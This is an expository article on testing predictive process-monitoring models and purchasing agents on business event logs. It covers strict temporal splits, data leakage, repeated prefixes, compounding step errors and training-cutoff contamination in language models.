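If an agent scores 94% on invoices from existing suppliers and 80% on invoices from new ones, its expected overall score is 93.3% when 5% of invoices come from new suppliers and 89.8% when 30% do. The share from new suppliers usually grows after launch, so a test on the first month can overestimate the score for the first year.

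Familiarity may not explain the whole gap between 94% and 80%, because the new suppliers' invoices could also be harder. To measure the effect of familiarity alone, the office can use Hendel's design. The office builds a second agent, replacing some of the other suppliers' invoices with an equal number of earlier invoices from the set-aside suppliers, and then scores both agents on the same later invoices.

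The margin of error depends on the number of suppliers as well as the number of invoices. When Gurov accounted for the dependence between lines from the same project, the confidence intervals for the factors affecting removal became 2.4 to 19 times as wide. If the office sets aside 40 suppliers with 50 invoices each, it should calculate the margin by resampling whole suppliers, just as it would resample whole months.

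## Splitting the event logs of a business process

A supplier can have invoices on both sides of a cut date, but each invoice falls on only one side. A purchase order can stay open for weeks, so the cut date can fall between two of its steps. Companies record these steps in an event log, a dated record of the steps in a process. One run through the process, such as one purchase order from creation to payment, is called a case.

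The field of predictive process monitoring forecasts how open cases will continue. Its models take a prefix, the first steps of a case, and can predict the next step, the outcome (such as whether the office will dispute the invoice) or the time until the case closes. Verenich, Dumas and colleagues (2018), in *Survey and cross-benchmark comparison of remaining time prediction methods*, write a case as a sequence of events ⟨e_1, …, e_n⟩, so its prefix of length k is ⟨e_1, …, e_k⟩. A finished order with six steps provides five prefixes with a known next step. An agent that takes over purchase orders also works from prefixes, since most of the orders it finds on its first day are already under way.

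### Why sorting cases by start date is not enough

Suppose the office's log of purchase orders runs from day 1 to day 120, no order takes more than 30 days, and the cut date is day 60. Five of the orders look like this:

| Order | Created | Closed | Split by start date | Strict temporal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Day 10 | Day 35 | Building | Building |
| B | Day 30 | Day 55 | Building | Building |
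| C | Day 50 | Day 80 | Building | Test, but only prefixes that end after day 60 |
| D | Day 70 | Day 98 | Test | Test, but only prefixes that end by day 90 |
| E | Day 95 | Still open on day 120 | Left out | Left out |

If the office splits the orders by start date, order C goes into the building data with A and B. An employee creates order C on day 50, a manager approves it on day 52, and the goods arrive on day 58. The invoice comes on day 66, the office disputes it on day 72, and it pays a corrected amount on day 80. On the cut date, nobody knows that the invoice will be disputed or that the order will take 30 days, but the data used to build the model includes both facts.

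Orders C and D are also both open from day 70 to day 80. If a clerk falls ill during that time and both orders have to wait, the building data already contain the delay that the model is supposed to predict for order D.

Verenich and colleagues acknowledged in their benchmark of 16 logs that cases still running at the cut date should technically go in neither set. But they kept these cases in the data used to build the models to avoid losing a significant number of cases.

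Leaving order C out altogether causes a different error. On day 61, a real office has many half-finished orders. A test with only orders created after day 60 starts with none, so its first weeks contain mostly short prefixes.

### The strict temporal split

Weytjens and De Weerdt (2021), in *Creating Unbiased Public Benchmark Datasets with Data Leakage Prevention*, worked out a procedure that deals with both errors. They applied it to nine public logs from the Business Process Intelligence Challenge, a yearly contest. The logs cover loan applications at a Dutch bank, building permits, purchase orders and university travel. The procedure has five steps:

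1. **Remove chronological outliers.** The purchasing log from the 2019 contest contained events dated as early as 1948 and as late as 2020. Weytjens and De Weerdt kept only cases that started in January 2018 or later and ended by February 2019.
2. **Correct the bias towards short cases at the end of the log.** They remove unfinished cases, along with all prefixes that end too close to the end of the log.
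3. **Keep only finished cases in the building data.** The last 20% of cases form the test set, and a case stays in the building data only if it closed before the cut date. Weytjens and De Weerdt call this strict temporal splitting.
4. **Restore running cases to the test set.** If a case was open on the cut date, its prefixes that end after that date go into the test. Order C contributes the prefixes that end on days 66 and 72.
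5. **Drop a few extremely long cases.** They remove up to 5% of cases, starting with the longest, and choose the limit that leaves the most cases for building.

The bias in step 2 arises because researchers need finished cases to know the right answers. Suppose equal numbers of 5-day and 30-day orders start every day. Among the orders created in the last 30 days of the log, only the 5-day orders have had time to close. These finished orders average 5 days, although the true average is 17.5. The number of open orders also appears to fall towards zero, which would distort the predictions of a model that uses the office's workload as an input.

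Let T be the last day of the log and L the longest time any case takes. An order created on or before day T − L closes by day T, so the log has complete information on every order open up to day T − L. After that day, some open orders may be missing. Weytjens and De Weerdt therefore remove all prefixes that end in the last L days. In the example, T − L is day 90, so order D keeps only its prefixes up to that day. Step 5 is necessary because a single order that stayed open for two years would otherwise lead to the removal of the last two years of the log.

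Strict splitting creates the same bias at the end of the building data, because quick orders are more likely to have closed before the cut date. Weytjens and De Weerdt leave each researcher to deal with this. The office could build only on orders created at least 30 days before the cut date, since the longest order takes 30 days, but it would lose more of its recent data.

The rules are also stricter than some agents need. On day 60, the office already knows the first three steps of order C, so an agent's search index could contain them as long as it leaves out the later ones. Weytjens and De Weerdt accept that next-step prediction doesn't strictly require finished cases, but warn that keeping the known steps of unfinished ones would still favour short cases. If an invoice usually follows a delivery within days but a return takes weeks, the known steps will contain too many invoices and too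 few returns.

The procedure also leaves the prefix of order C that ends on day 58 out of both sets, although an agent deployed on day 60 would find the order in that state. An office could add this prefix to the test set, because the order's next step comes after the cut date.

### What the strict split costs

The 2019 purchasing log, which researchers have also used to test a purchasing agent, shrinks from 251,465 cases to 84,233 for building, about a third. Weytjens and De Weerdt report these figures for six of their logs:

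| Log | Cases before | Cases for building | Cases in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, 2012 | 12,183 | 7,019 | 2,468 |
| Building permits, 2015 | 5,641 | 3,311 | 1,116 |
| Loans, 2017 | 31,497 | 21,404 | 7,902 |
| Purchasing, 2019 | 251,465 | 84,233 | 86,905 |
| Domestic travel, 2020 | 6,087 | 53 | 522 |
| International travel, 2020 | 1,440 | 0 | 0 |

The purchasing log has more cases in the test data than in the training data because its orders stay open for a median of 64 days. Of the 86,905 test cases, 52,676 lack their early prefixes because they were already running at the cut date, and only 5,327 have all their prefixes. The test period runs only from 19 July to 11 September 2018, so a score on this test doesn't measure performance at the end of the year.

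How many cases remain also depends on the version of the log. In the master's thesis *Enhancing the Reliability of Model Evaluations in Predictive Process Monitoring*, van Rooijen (2025) applied the procedure to 23 logs. From a version of the domestic travel log with 10,500 cases, he kept 7,692 for building. But seven of the 23 logs lost so many cases that he considered them unsuitable for testing, and one of these had no cases left.

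Training a model on less data doesn't necessarily make it worse. In *Evaluating Predictive Business Process Monitoring Approaches on Small Event Logs*, Käppel, Jablonski and Schönig (2021) gradually removed training cases while keeping the test data fixed. Results usually became much worse only after they had removed at least 95% of the cases, and removing the oldest cases often improved them. For permits in one municipality, a neural network's accuracy at predicting the next step rose from 16% to 28% when the researchers dropped the oldest 60% of cases, but fell to 14% when they dropped 60% at random. They suggest that the process may have changed over time. Strict splitting is less favourable, however, because it removes some of the most recent training cases.

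### How the error changes

Weytjens and De Weerdt tested how much the split matters by training a small neural network to predict the remaining time. They began with an ordinary split by start date, with the last 10% of cases as the test set, and added their corrections one at a time, producing seven versions of each log. The average error varied considerably across versions. The differences in error don't measure leakage alone, because several of the corrections also change which prefixes the network makes predictions for.

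Van Rooijen compared published errors with errors on strictly split logs. He reran two neural networks, ProcessTransformer and PGTNet, and added a baseline that always predicts the median remaining time in the building data. The average errors, in days, were:

| Log | Model | Published error | Error on the strict split | Error of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, 2012 | ProcessTransformer | 4.60 | 8.38 | 7.92 |
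| Loans, 2012 | PGTNet | 2.31 | 9.21 | 7.92 |
| Domestic travel, 2020 | ProcessTransformer | 2.44 | 5.50 | 4.85 |
| Domestic travel, 2020 | PGTNet | 1.19 | 5.45 | 4.85 |

The errors were two to five times as large as the published ones, and both networks did worse than predicting a constant. But the split may not be the only reason. Van Rooijen trained each model only once, kept the published settings, and had trouble getting the original code to work on new data. ProcessTransformer's predictions had almost no correlation with the true times on any log, which could also mean the rerun was faulty. PGTNet did learn something from the building permits, where it beat the median in four of five municipalities.

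Scores for predicting the next step mostly changed less. ProcessTransformer's F1 fell from a published 0.83 to 0.80 on the 2012 loan log and rose from 0.87 to 0.92 on a log of traffic fines. On a help desk log it fell from 0.82 to 0.28, and the model did especially badly on cases with activities that were absent from the training data.

### Repeated prefixes

Even after a strict split, many of the sequences in the test also occur in the building data. *A Discussion on Generalization in Next-Activity Prediction* (Abb, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2023) measured this overlap in five widely used logs. It counted two prefixes as identical if they had the same steps in the same order, whatever the dates, amounts or employees. Each log was given five random splits and one split by start date, all with 20% of the cases in the test. In every split, more than 80% of the test prefixes also occurred in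 the building data, and in two logs the share was close to 100%.

Abb and colleagues then built a simple lookup that finds each test prefix in the building data and predicts the step that followed it most often. If the prefix is new, the lookup uses only its last step. They compared this with MPPN, a neural network that also receives details such as who performed each step. On the two logs with almost complete overlap, the lookup and the network were equally accurate. On the other three, the network was more accurate by a few percentage points.

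No predictor that sees only the steps can be right every time, because identical prefixes can continue differently. Suppose 100 test orders have reached the point where the goods have arrived, and 70 continue with an invoice and 30 with a return. The best single prediction is "invoice", which is right 70% of the time. If n(x, a) is the number of times step a follows prefix x in the test, and N is the total number of test prefixes, the highest possible accuracy is

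(1/N) × Σ max n(x, a),

where the maximum is over the possible next steps a and the sum is over all distinct prefixes x. On the two logs with almost complete overlap, both methods came very close to this limit. MPPN's small lead on the others might come from its extra information about each case, so it doesn't show that the network copes better with new sequences.

Splitting by date can't remove this repetition, because a business process is designed to happen the same way each time. After strict splitting and some further filtering, the purchasing log still has 914,988 prefixes, but only 40,058 are distinct, and the ten most common make up 59% of the total. The building permit log is at the other extreme, where 168,344 of 201,243 prefixes are distinct.

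A test that repeats the same few sequences gives a fair estimate of next year's accuracy if next year's orders will follow those sequences too. Abb and colleagues ask whether a model needs to generalise at all when behaviour repeats this much. But the high score is not evidence that the model can handle a new procedure, or that a complicated model has learned more than a lookup table.

A date split can also show whether a repeated prefix is still followed by the same steps. After the approval limit changed, for example, a mid-sized order still goes through the same steps up to goods receipt, but a manager's signature now comes next instead of payment.

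As with known and new suppliers, the office can report separate scores for prefixes that occur in the building data and prefixes that don't, since a reorganisation could make new prefixes much more common. Van Rooijen makes a finer split, grouping test prefixes by how many steps one would have to insert, delete, replace or swap to match a prefix from the building data. On the 2012 loans, one model had an F1 of 0.65 overall but did much worse on prefixes it hadn't seen.

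### Counting against language models

Simple methods remained competitive when researchers used both the strict split and much larger models. Weytjens and Weber (2026), in *David vs. Goliath in Next Activity Prediction*, tested next-step prediction on seven logs. Their baseline ignores everything except the last step, a_k, and predicts the step that most often followed it in the building data:

prediction = the step a with the highest P(a | a_k).

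The comparison covered counting, neural networks trained only on the logs, and fine-tuned language models from the GPT-2 and Qwen-3 families, the largest with 4 billion parameters. On average, the language models beat counting on only two logs, the loan applications from 2012 and 2017. Small networks of the same general type as the language models, but trained from scratch, often did better than both. Counting took one or two seconds, while fine-tuning a Qwen-3 model took between 4 minutes and almost 5 hours.

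Van Rooijen also found that a more complex model helped most on the same two sets of loan applications. He compared ProcessTransformer with a baseline that predicts from the most similar prefix in the building data. ProcessTransformer's accuracy was more than 6 percentage points higher on only those two of the eight logs.

The two studies disagree about how well counting from the last step alone works. In van Rooijen's tests, this method was right only 45% of the time on the 2012 loans and 9% on the purchasing log, far below ProcessTransformer. He suggests that the strict split removed the advantage simple baselines had in Abb and colleagues' work. But Abb and colleagues' lookup used the whole prefix, so it is closer to his similar-prefix baseline, which did well. Weytjens and Weber also used the strict split, so it can't explain why counting did so much better in their tests. The difference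 may come from how the studies prepared the logs, or from an error in one of the implementations.

The comparison by Weytjens and Weber tested language models on step sequences alone, so it doesn't show that they are of little use in an office. The researchers had replaced the layers that normally handle words, so the models received each step as a code instead of a name, and they received no invoices or emails. An agent that reads those documents has information that the step sequence lacks. GPT-2 also dates from 2019, and even the largest Qwen-3 model in the test is small by current standards. The result still gives the office a simple check. If an agent's choice of next step is no more accurate than counting, its score is no evidence that it understands the orders.

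A model can also have high accuracy while failing on rare steps. On the purchasing log, the models of Weytjens and Weber had high accuracy but a very low macro-F1, which averages F1 over the types of step, counting each type equally. They had learned the common steps but largely failed to learn the others. In an accounts office, the rare steps might include disputes and cancelled payments, where mistakes can be expensive.

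### How recent benchmarks split their logs

Benchmark builders still don't agree on how to split event logs. In his keynote *Cracking the Nut*, De Weerdt (2023) listed random splits for predicting outcomes and remaining times among the field's widespread bad practices. He advised researchers to consider what a model will have to do in practice and to make the test data hard.

Some splits that researchers described as chronological were not. *Towards Reproducibility in Predictive Process Mining* (Stritzel, Hühnerbein et al., 2025) examined the code behind three frequently cited models. For one, the developers had split the file by line count, which could divide a case, and the cases in their help desk file weren't in date order. The developers of ProcessTransformer had sorted events by time but ignored overlaps between cases, so they had in effect simply split the log by case. In the third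 study, the researchers had sorted cases by end date and removed those that the split divided, but had prepared some inputs on the full log before splitting it.

Stritzel and colleagues rebuilt the three models in a common software library and corrected several of these leaks. For their own comparison, however, they assigned 80% of cases to training, 10% to validation and 10% to the test by case number, regardless of date. They consider repeated sequences across the split "expected and valid", and recommend splitting finished cases by date when a researcher suspects drift. They also list the option of putting all copies of a sequence in the same set, which prevents exact repetition between sets. Such a test suits an office about to introduce new procedures, but it would underestimate performance on routine orders.

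The newest benchmark, from *Predicting Process-Level Behavior* (Grohs, Kirchdorfer and Rehse, 2026), comes close to the strict split. It uses the first 70% of the days in each log for training, the next 10% for validation and the last 20% for testing. Training cases must end within the training period, and the test set includes the cases already running when the test period begins. Near the end of a log, where recording stops, the number of open cases can fall almost to zero. The benchmark uses a statistical method to find where this decline begins, instead of subtracting the longest case duration, and cuts the log there before splitting it.

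Grohs and colleagues compared methods for forecasting how many cases would be open each day, which matters for staffing. Some methods forecast the daily totals directly, while others predicted each case separately and added up the results. On simulated loan applications, the best direct method was off by an average of 24 open cases a day, compared with 122 for the best case-by-case model when it also had to rely on a forecast of new arrivals. Case-by-case models did better on three of the eight real logs, partly because their errors canceled out.

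The larger errors occurred mainly because these models underestimated how long slow cases would stay open. The bias towards short cases at the end of the building data may contribute, although Grohs and colleagues didn't test this. An office that plans its staffing from such predictions could have too few people, even if the predictions are accurate for most orders.

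## A purchasing agent tested on later cases

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) used the 2019 purchasing log to show how a company could audit an agent before deploying it. They worked out which decisions the past record supports, built a simple agent from the earlier cases, and tested it on the later ones.

The log comes from a multinational maker of paints and coatings operating from the Netherlands. According to *BPI Challenge 2019*, the official description of the data, the log contains 1,595,923 events of 42 types, performed by 607 people and 20 automated systems. Each case is one line of a purchase order, so an order for tins and lids counts as two cases. The 251,734 cases come from 76,349 orders. Pal and Bhattacharya sorted the cases by completion date, built the agent on the first 80% (201,387 cases) and tested it on the last 20% (50,347 cases).

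### How the agent decides

The agent is a table, with no language model. For each "state", the table lists how often each next step followed in the data used to build it. A state combines the latest step, the type of item, the rule for matching goods with invoices, a value band, and whether a person or an automated system acted. This gives 668 states, compared with 42 if the state is only the latest step.

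Let N(s) be the number of times state s occurs in the building data, and N(s, a) the number of times action a followed it. The past share of the action is then π(a | s) = N(s, a) / N(s). The agent takes the action with the highest share unless the state is rare, ambiguous or risky. Ambiguity is measured by entropy, in bits:

H(s) = −Σ π(a | s) × log₂ π(a | s),

where the sum runs over the possible actions. If one action always follows, the entropy is 0. Two equally common actions give 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. The risk score w(s) depends on the value of the purchase and on whether the step is one of 18 exceptional ones, such as a price change or a cancelled goods receipt. The agent hands the decision to a human if

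N(s) < τ, or H(s) > h_0, or w(s) > w_0.

Pal and Bhattacharya set τ to 50 and w_0 to 0.6, and tried several values of h_0. A limit of 2 bits is fairly lenient. If one action has a share of 60% and four others have 10% each, the entropy is only 1.77 bits, so the agent would act alone with an expected error rate of 40%.

They also calculated the share of decisions with little past support. If N is the total number of decisions, this share is

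B(τ) = (1/N) × Σ N(s, a),

where the sum covers only those pairs of state and action that occur fewer than τ times. For the full log, the result was 1.7% at τ = 50 and 12.5% at τ = 1,000. Counting states alone gives only 4.6% at τ = 1,000, because a log can contain many examples of a situation and few of a particular response to it.

These shares come from the whole log, so each decision counts towards its own support and that of earlier decisions. For an audit on a given date, the office should instead calculate the share of later decisions whose pair was rare in the records up to that date.

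### Results on the later cases

The table shows the results for three entropy limits. Predicted step accuracy is the past share of the most common action, averaged over the steps the agent takes itself. A case counts as safely completed if every step either matched the record or went to a human, who is assumed to be always right.

| | Limit of 1.5 bits | Limit of 2.0 bits | Limit of 2.25 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
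| Step accuracy, predicted | 72.1% | 67.5% | 65.4% |
| Step accuracy, achieved | 68.4% | 63.7% | 61.5% |
| Cases safely completed, predicted | 52.0% | 40.4% | 35.4% |
| Cases safely completed, achieved | 55.6% | 49.6% | 45.2% |
| Cases with neither help nor error | 3.3% | 16.1% | 23.1% |
| Human touches per case | 3.02 | 2.26 | 1.90 |

A looser limit saves human work but lets more errors through. At 2.0 bits, the agent handled 42.3% of the later cases without human help, but only 16.1% with neither help nor error. It therefore departed from the record at least once in about 62% of the cases it handled alone.

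The share of cases with neither help nor error rose sharply between 1.5 and 2.0 bits because of 33 states with entropies in that range. They account for 13.4% of the later decisions, but 69.1% of the later cases pass through at least one of them. Most of these states involve routine steps, such as creating an order line or recording a delivery. A small change in the limit can therefore affect most cases while affecting few decisions.

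### How step errors compound

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and one error spoils the case, its chance of getting all t steps right is p^t. At 95% accuracy per step, it gets 74% of six-step cases right and 36% of 20-step cases. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, solve the formula for the number of steps an agent can complete with a success rate of q:

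t = ln(q) / ln(p).

For a success rate of 50%, this gives about 13 steps at 95% accuracy and about 69 at 99%. The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects a mistake.

Pal and Bhattacharya's prediction for whole cases lets accuracy vary between states but treats the agent's successes at different steps of a case as independent. The prediction was too pessimistic. At 2.0 bits, the agent safely completed 49.6% of cases instead of the predicted 40.4%, even though its step accuracy was lower than predicted.

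The reason is that successes tend to occur together. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates this with a coin toss that decides two steps. If both steps succeed on heads, each has a success rate of ½, and so does the whole task, although the product of the two rates is ¼. If one step succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the task always fails, although the product is still ¼.

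The accounts office might have a milder version of the first pattern. Suppose 80% of its orders are routine, and the agent gets 90% of their steps right. On the other 20%, it gets only 40% right. The average step accuracy is 80%, so the product formula predicts that the agent will get 0.8⁴ = 41% of four-step orders entirely right. The true figure is

0.8 × 0.9⁴ + 0.2 × 0.4⁴ = 53%,

because the awkward orders contain most of the errors. Pal and Bhattacharya explain their own result in a similar way: once a case is on the predictable main route, the agent's later decisions tend to succeed together.

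Dependence between errors doesn't always help. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a study of agents that work out value-added tax, notes that accuracy on whole cases can also fall below the product, for instance when agents introduce new errors as they pass work to each other. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, treats independence as a useful starting assumption that experiments have not confirmed. An office with complete past cases can avoid the assumption by counting how many cases the agent gets entirely right.

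A language model's own earlier mistakes can also make it less accurate. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, and had them keep a running total as new words arrived. The more wrong totals the researchers planted in the history, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect.

A replay of recorded cases can't detect such a decline, because the agent receives the true history at every step, whatever it chose before. This hardly affects the share of cases completed, since a single mismatch already counts as a failure. But the step accuracy of 63.7% and the 2.26 human touches include steps that come after a mismatch. In deployment, the agent would be working on an order it had already mishandled, and it might take more steps than the record contains. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points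 out that repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80.

### Matching what people did

This test counts an action as correct if it matches the next step in the record. Pal and Bhattacharya acknowledge that this measures imitation. Neither a match nor a mismatch shows for certain whether the action was a good one.

Some of the recorded steps aren't the buyer's decisions. One of the 42 event types is "Vendor creates invoice", and staff can't properly record a delivery until the goods arrive. If the agent chooses "Record Goods Receipt" and the supplier's invoice comes first, the test counts an error, even though the agent only guessed wrong about whether the goods or the invoice would arrive first. For most items, the company allows either order as long as it withholds payment until the goods arrive. Abb and colleagues give similar examples of steps that can occur in any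 order.

Staff also take steps they don't need to. *Balancing Efficiency and Risk in Procure to Pay*, by Porter, Masse and colleagues, analyses the same log to answer the company's compliance questions. In the largest group of purchases, staff didn't need to remove a payment block if the goods had arrived by the time of the invoice, but they removed one in 21% of these cases. The median time from order to payment was 91 days when they did and 72 when they didn't. An agent would lose points for skipping this unnecessary step.

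Other recorded steps break the company's rules. Porter and colleagues checked both the order of the steps and the amounts, and found that only 43.7% of completed service purchases were compliant. Some of the mismatched amounts may come from how staff entered quantities, or from rounding when the company anonymised the data. Still, an agent can score well on these purchases by repeating what staff usually did, even when it broke the rules.

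A test of imitation would put an agent designed to improve the process at a particular disadvantage, because it would mark a faster route wrong whenever staff had taken a slower one. *Prescriptive Business Process Monitoring for Recommending Next Best Actions* (2020) used a sample of the same log to recommend steps that would shorten a case, instead of the steps most likely to come next. The log can't show what would have happened if staff had taken the faster route, so an office would need a simulation or a live trial to find out.

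The published log also lacks some of the most important decisions. *Efficient and Compliant Purchase Order Handling*, by Gutermuth, Lahann and colleagues, notes that the log leaves out the approval procedures for purchase orders and invoice settlement. The test therefore can't show whether an agent would send a $3,000 invoice to the right manager.

The results also don't predict how well an agent with a language model would do. It could handle a state with no past examples by reading the invoice and applying a written rule, but it could also misread an invoice in a state with thousands of examples. Pal and Bhattacharya argue that a more detailed agent usually has less support in each state, because documents and memory divide the same record into more states. That is true of an agent that relies on counts, but a language model can also draw on general knowledge. For an agent with a language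 model, the table of frequencies is more useful as a baseline and as a guide to where the office has few test examples.

### Whether the shortfall came from drift

Step accuracy at 2.0 bits was 3.8 percentage points lower than predicted. Over all limits from 1.0 to 3.0 bits, the average difference was 3.4 points. Drift is a plausible cause because the work changed during the year. Porter and colleagues found that deliveries from one supplier moved to automatic recording in February 2018, and that automated systems began recording most of another supplier's invoices that August.

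But the prediction would have been somewhat too high even without drift, because the agent picks the action that was most common in the building data, and some actions are the most common partly by luck. Suppose two actions are equally likely in a state that occurs 50 times. On average, the more common one will have a 55.6% share in the building data, but it will be right only 50% of the time in future. With 1,000 occurrences, its average share is 51.3%.

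This bias is probably small here, because about 95% of events in the full log belong to states with at least 1,000 examples, and the bias is close to zero when one action is clearly ahead. But lines of the same order may well move through the process together, which would make the bias larger.

Sorting by completion date also affects the result in two opposite ways. Like strict temporal splitting, it keeps later outcomes out of the building data, but it leaves the early steps of the test cases in the test. Orders often stay open for weeks, so many test decisions probably date from before the cut, when the building cases were also under way. That overlap would hide some of the drift. Sorting this way also puts too many quick orders in the building data and too many slow ones in the test. If slow orders are harder to predict, accuracy would fall even though the work hadn't changed.

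Unfinished cases add to the uncertainty. Porter and colleagues counted 54,582 of them, 22% of the cases they analysed. Pal and Bhattacharya must have kept these cases, because the two parts of their split add up to the whole log. The "completion date" of an unfinished case can only be the date of its last recorded step. Many of these cases probably ended up in the test, where a new order with two recorded steps could count as safely completed before any invoice arrived. They had little effect on average case length, though, since the later cases average 6.5 events and the earlier ones 6.3.

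The share of decisions handed to humans differed more than accuracy did. At 2.0 bits, the rule hands over 28% of the decisions in the full log and roughly 41% in the later cases, based on 2.26 touches per case. The later cases apparently contained more rare, ambiguous or risky states. This could be drift in the mix of work or another effect of sorting by completion date.

Pal and Bhattacharya did not run the agent on a random split, so nobody knows how large the shortfall would have been without a difference in dates. In the closest comparison on this log, *ERP-RiskBench*, Mishra (2026) trained models to flag purchases that broke the matching rules. The models scored 0.08 to 0.12 higher on a random split than on a split by date and supplier, using the Matthews correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. This is weak evidence about the purchasing agent because the task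 is different and the split changes dates and suppliers together. Mishra also reports some p-values as low as 0.008, but the test described in the paper can't give a value below about 0.03 with five folds.

### A comparison that would settle the question

To separate drift from the other explanations, the same agent has to run on a random and a strict temporal split with equal amounts of building data. The design below combines Roth's matching of sample sizes with Hendel's method of scoring two versions of a model on the same records:

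1. Remove unfinished cases and impossible dates, and choose a cut date. Set aside half of the purchase orders at random for testing, keeping all lines of an order together.
2. From the other half, build a "past" agent on n cases that closed before the cut date. Use only cases that started early enough for slow ones to have closed too.
3. Build a "mixed" agent on n cases drawn at random from the whole period of that same half. Calculate each agent's value bands and frequencies from its own building cases.
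4. Score the mixed agent on set-aside decisions from the whole period. This is the random-split result.
5. Score both agents on the set-aside decisions made after the cut date. The past agent's score is the strict temporal result.

The handover rule should be off for this comparison. Otherwise the two agents would hand over different decisions, and their accuracies would be measured on different steps.

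Suppose the mixed agent scores 66% on the whole period and 65% on the later decisions, while the past agent scores 62% on the later decisions. The random split then gives a score 4 points higher than the temporal split. One point of that gap comes from the later decisions being harder, even for an agent built partly on later cases, and the other 3 come from the past agent having no later cases to learn from.

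The office should also measure how far each agent's achieved accuracy falls short of its predicted accuracy. The mixed agent's building cases and random test cases come from the same period, so its shortfall on that test would mainly reflect luck in picking the most common action. If that shortfall were also close to 4 points, drift would not be needed to explain Pal and Bhattacharya's result. If it were close to zero and the past agent's were not, drift would be the more likely cause.

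The log covers little more than a year and its cases often take months, so it allows only a few cut dates, and the result could be specific to one season.

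## When the language model has already read about the test period

The purchasing agent was a table of past frequencies, so a cut date on the company's log covered everything in the table. An agent built on a language model also draws on the text the developer used to train the model, and the office can't apply a cut date to that text. Suppose the office tests an agent on decisions from the first half of 2026, and the model's training text runs to June 2026. If a supplier went bankrupt in April, the agent may refuse to pay it a deposit in a test decision from February because the model already contains news of the bankruptcy.

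Whether this can happen depends on the as-of date and the training cutoff. The as-of date is the past date that the agent has to treat as the present, here the day in February. The training cutoff is the stated end of the model's training text. The model could have memorised an outcome that became public between the two dates, but not a later one, provided the stated cutoff is correct.

Most of the office's outcomes are private, including which invoices it disputed. The risk comes mainly from public events that affect those outcomes, such as bankruptcies, port closures and tax changes. The risk also comes from public test data. The 2019 purchasing log and several analyses of it have been online for years, so a language model tested on the log's later cases may have learned about them in training.

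Later knowledge can also lower a score. If a country raised its sales tax in January 2026, a model trained in mid-2026 might apply the new rate to an invoice from 2025.

### Why a published cutoff is not a guarantee

The simplest precaution is to test only on tasks from after the training cutoff, but published cutoffs are unreliable. Paleka, Goel and colleagues point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that developers publish these dates to tell users when answers may become unreliable, not to separate building data from test data. The date may cover only the main training run, with some newer information added later through user feedback. Some developers publish no date at all.

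Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they asked when Presidents Biden and Xi had met in 2023, the model answered that it knew of no meeting. When they told it beforehand that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November, which officials had announced only on 8 November. The test shows that a model's denial is weak evidence that it lacks a piece of information. The correct answer doesn't prove that the model had later training data, because the press had discussed a November visit in October and the model could have guessed the day.

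A model's system prompt can also contain facts from after its training cutoff. The system prompt for Anthropic's chat service reportedly mentioned the January 2025 presidential inauguration, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a buffer of a few months after the stated cutoff or using the model's release date instead. The release date is safer, because most developers don't change a model's weights after releasing it. It also excludes fewer test tasks than it used to, because cutoffs have moved closer to release dates. Anthropic's documentation page *Claude Fable 5.1* lists June 2026 as both the model's "reliable knowledge cutoff" and its "training data cutoff", and 1 September 2026 as its release date. An office that used the release date would lose two to three months of test tasks. It would also have no safe tasks on the day of release,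 and would have to wait until December to have three months of them.

The choice of test questions can give away answers even to a model with no later knowledge. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100, and a tester puts the question to a model in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the tester can only know the answer in 2025 if it is "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one forecasting benchmark and 10% in another had this kind of flaw. They recommend using only questions that the tester could have settled by the time of the test, whatever the answer. An office makes the same mistake if it asks an agent which orders will close by the export date but includes only orders that had closed by then.

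### Why comparing scores before and after the cutoff fails

Testers who also want to use older tasks often compare a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff. If the model does better on the older tasks, they suspect that it memorised the outcomes. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this comparison can't separate memorised outcomes from legitimate knowledge.

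They measure error with the Brier score. If P is the forecast probability of an event, and Y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the score is

(P − Y)².

A lower Brier score is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. To allow for some questions being harder than others, Zhang and Stadie subtract the model's Brier score from that of human forecasters on the same question, so a positive result means the model did better than the human forecasters.

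They scored five models on questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasts about real events. For each model, they kept only questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after its documented cutoff, so it should not have been able to memorise the answers. They then split each model's questions at the median date. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061, so the usual check would have flagged all four for leakage.

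The likely reason is that a model legitimately has more information about the time near its cutoff. Training text that runs to December covers current governments, pending court cases and recent prices, which helps more with questions about February than about August. Zhang and Stadie call this effect recency. It produces the same pattern as memorised outcomes, because both depend on how far a question is from the cutoff.

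The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff and therefore the shortest test period. When the researchers limited all five models to that period, from March to July 2026, the differences shrank to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant. They take this as support for the documented cutoffs. However, the check would reveal only training text from March 2026 or later. If GPT-5, with a documented cutoff of September 2024, had seen text from early 2025, dropping the older questions would have hidden that. The 30-day margin is also shorter than the few months that Paleka and colleagues recommend.

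The main argument doesn't depend on this experiment, because Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores alone can't reveal the amount of leakage. Let m be a model's measured average error on questions from before its cutoff, m₀ the error it would have had with legitimate information only, and L the reduction due to memorised outcomes. Then

m = m₀ − L,

and the test reveals only m. Suppose two models both have an error of 0.15 before the cutoff and 0.20 after it. One has memorised nothing and does better on the older questions because of recency, so m₀ is 0.15 and L is 0. The other would have had an error of 0.20 on the older questions, but memorised outcomes reduced it by 0.05. Their test results are identical.

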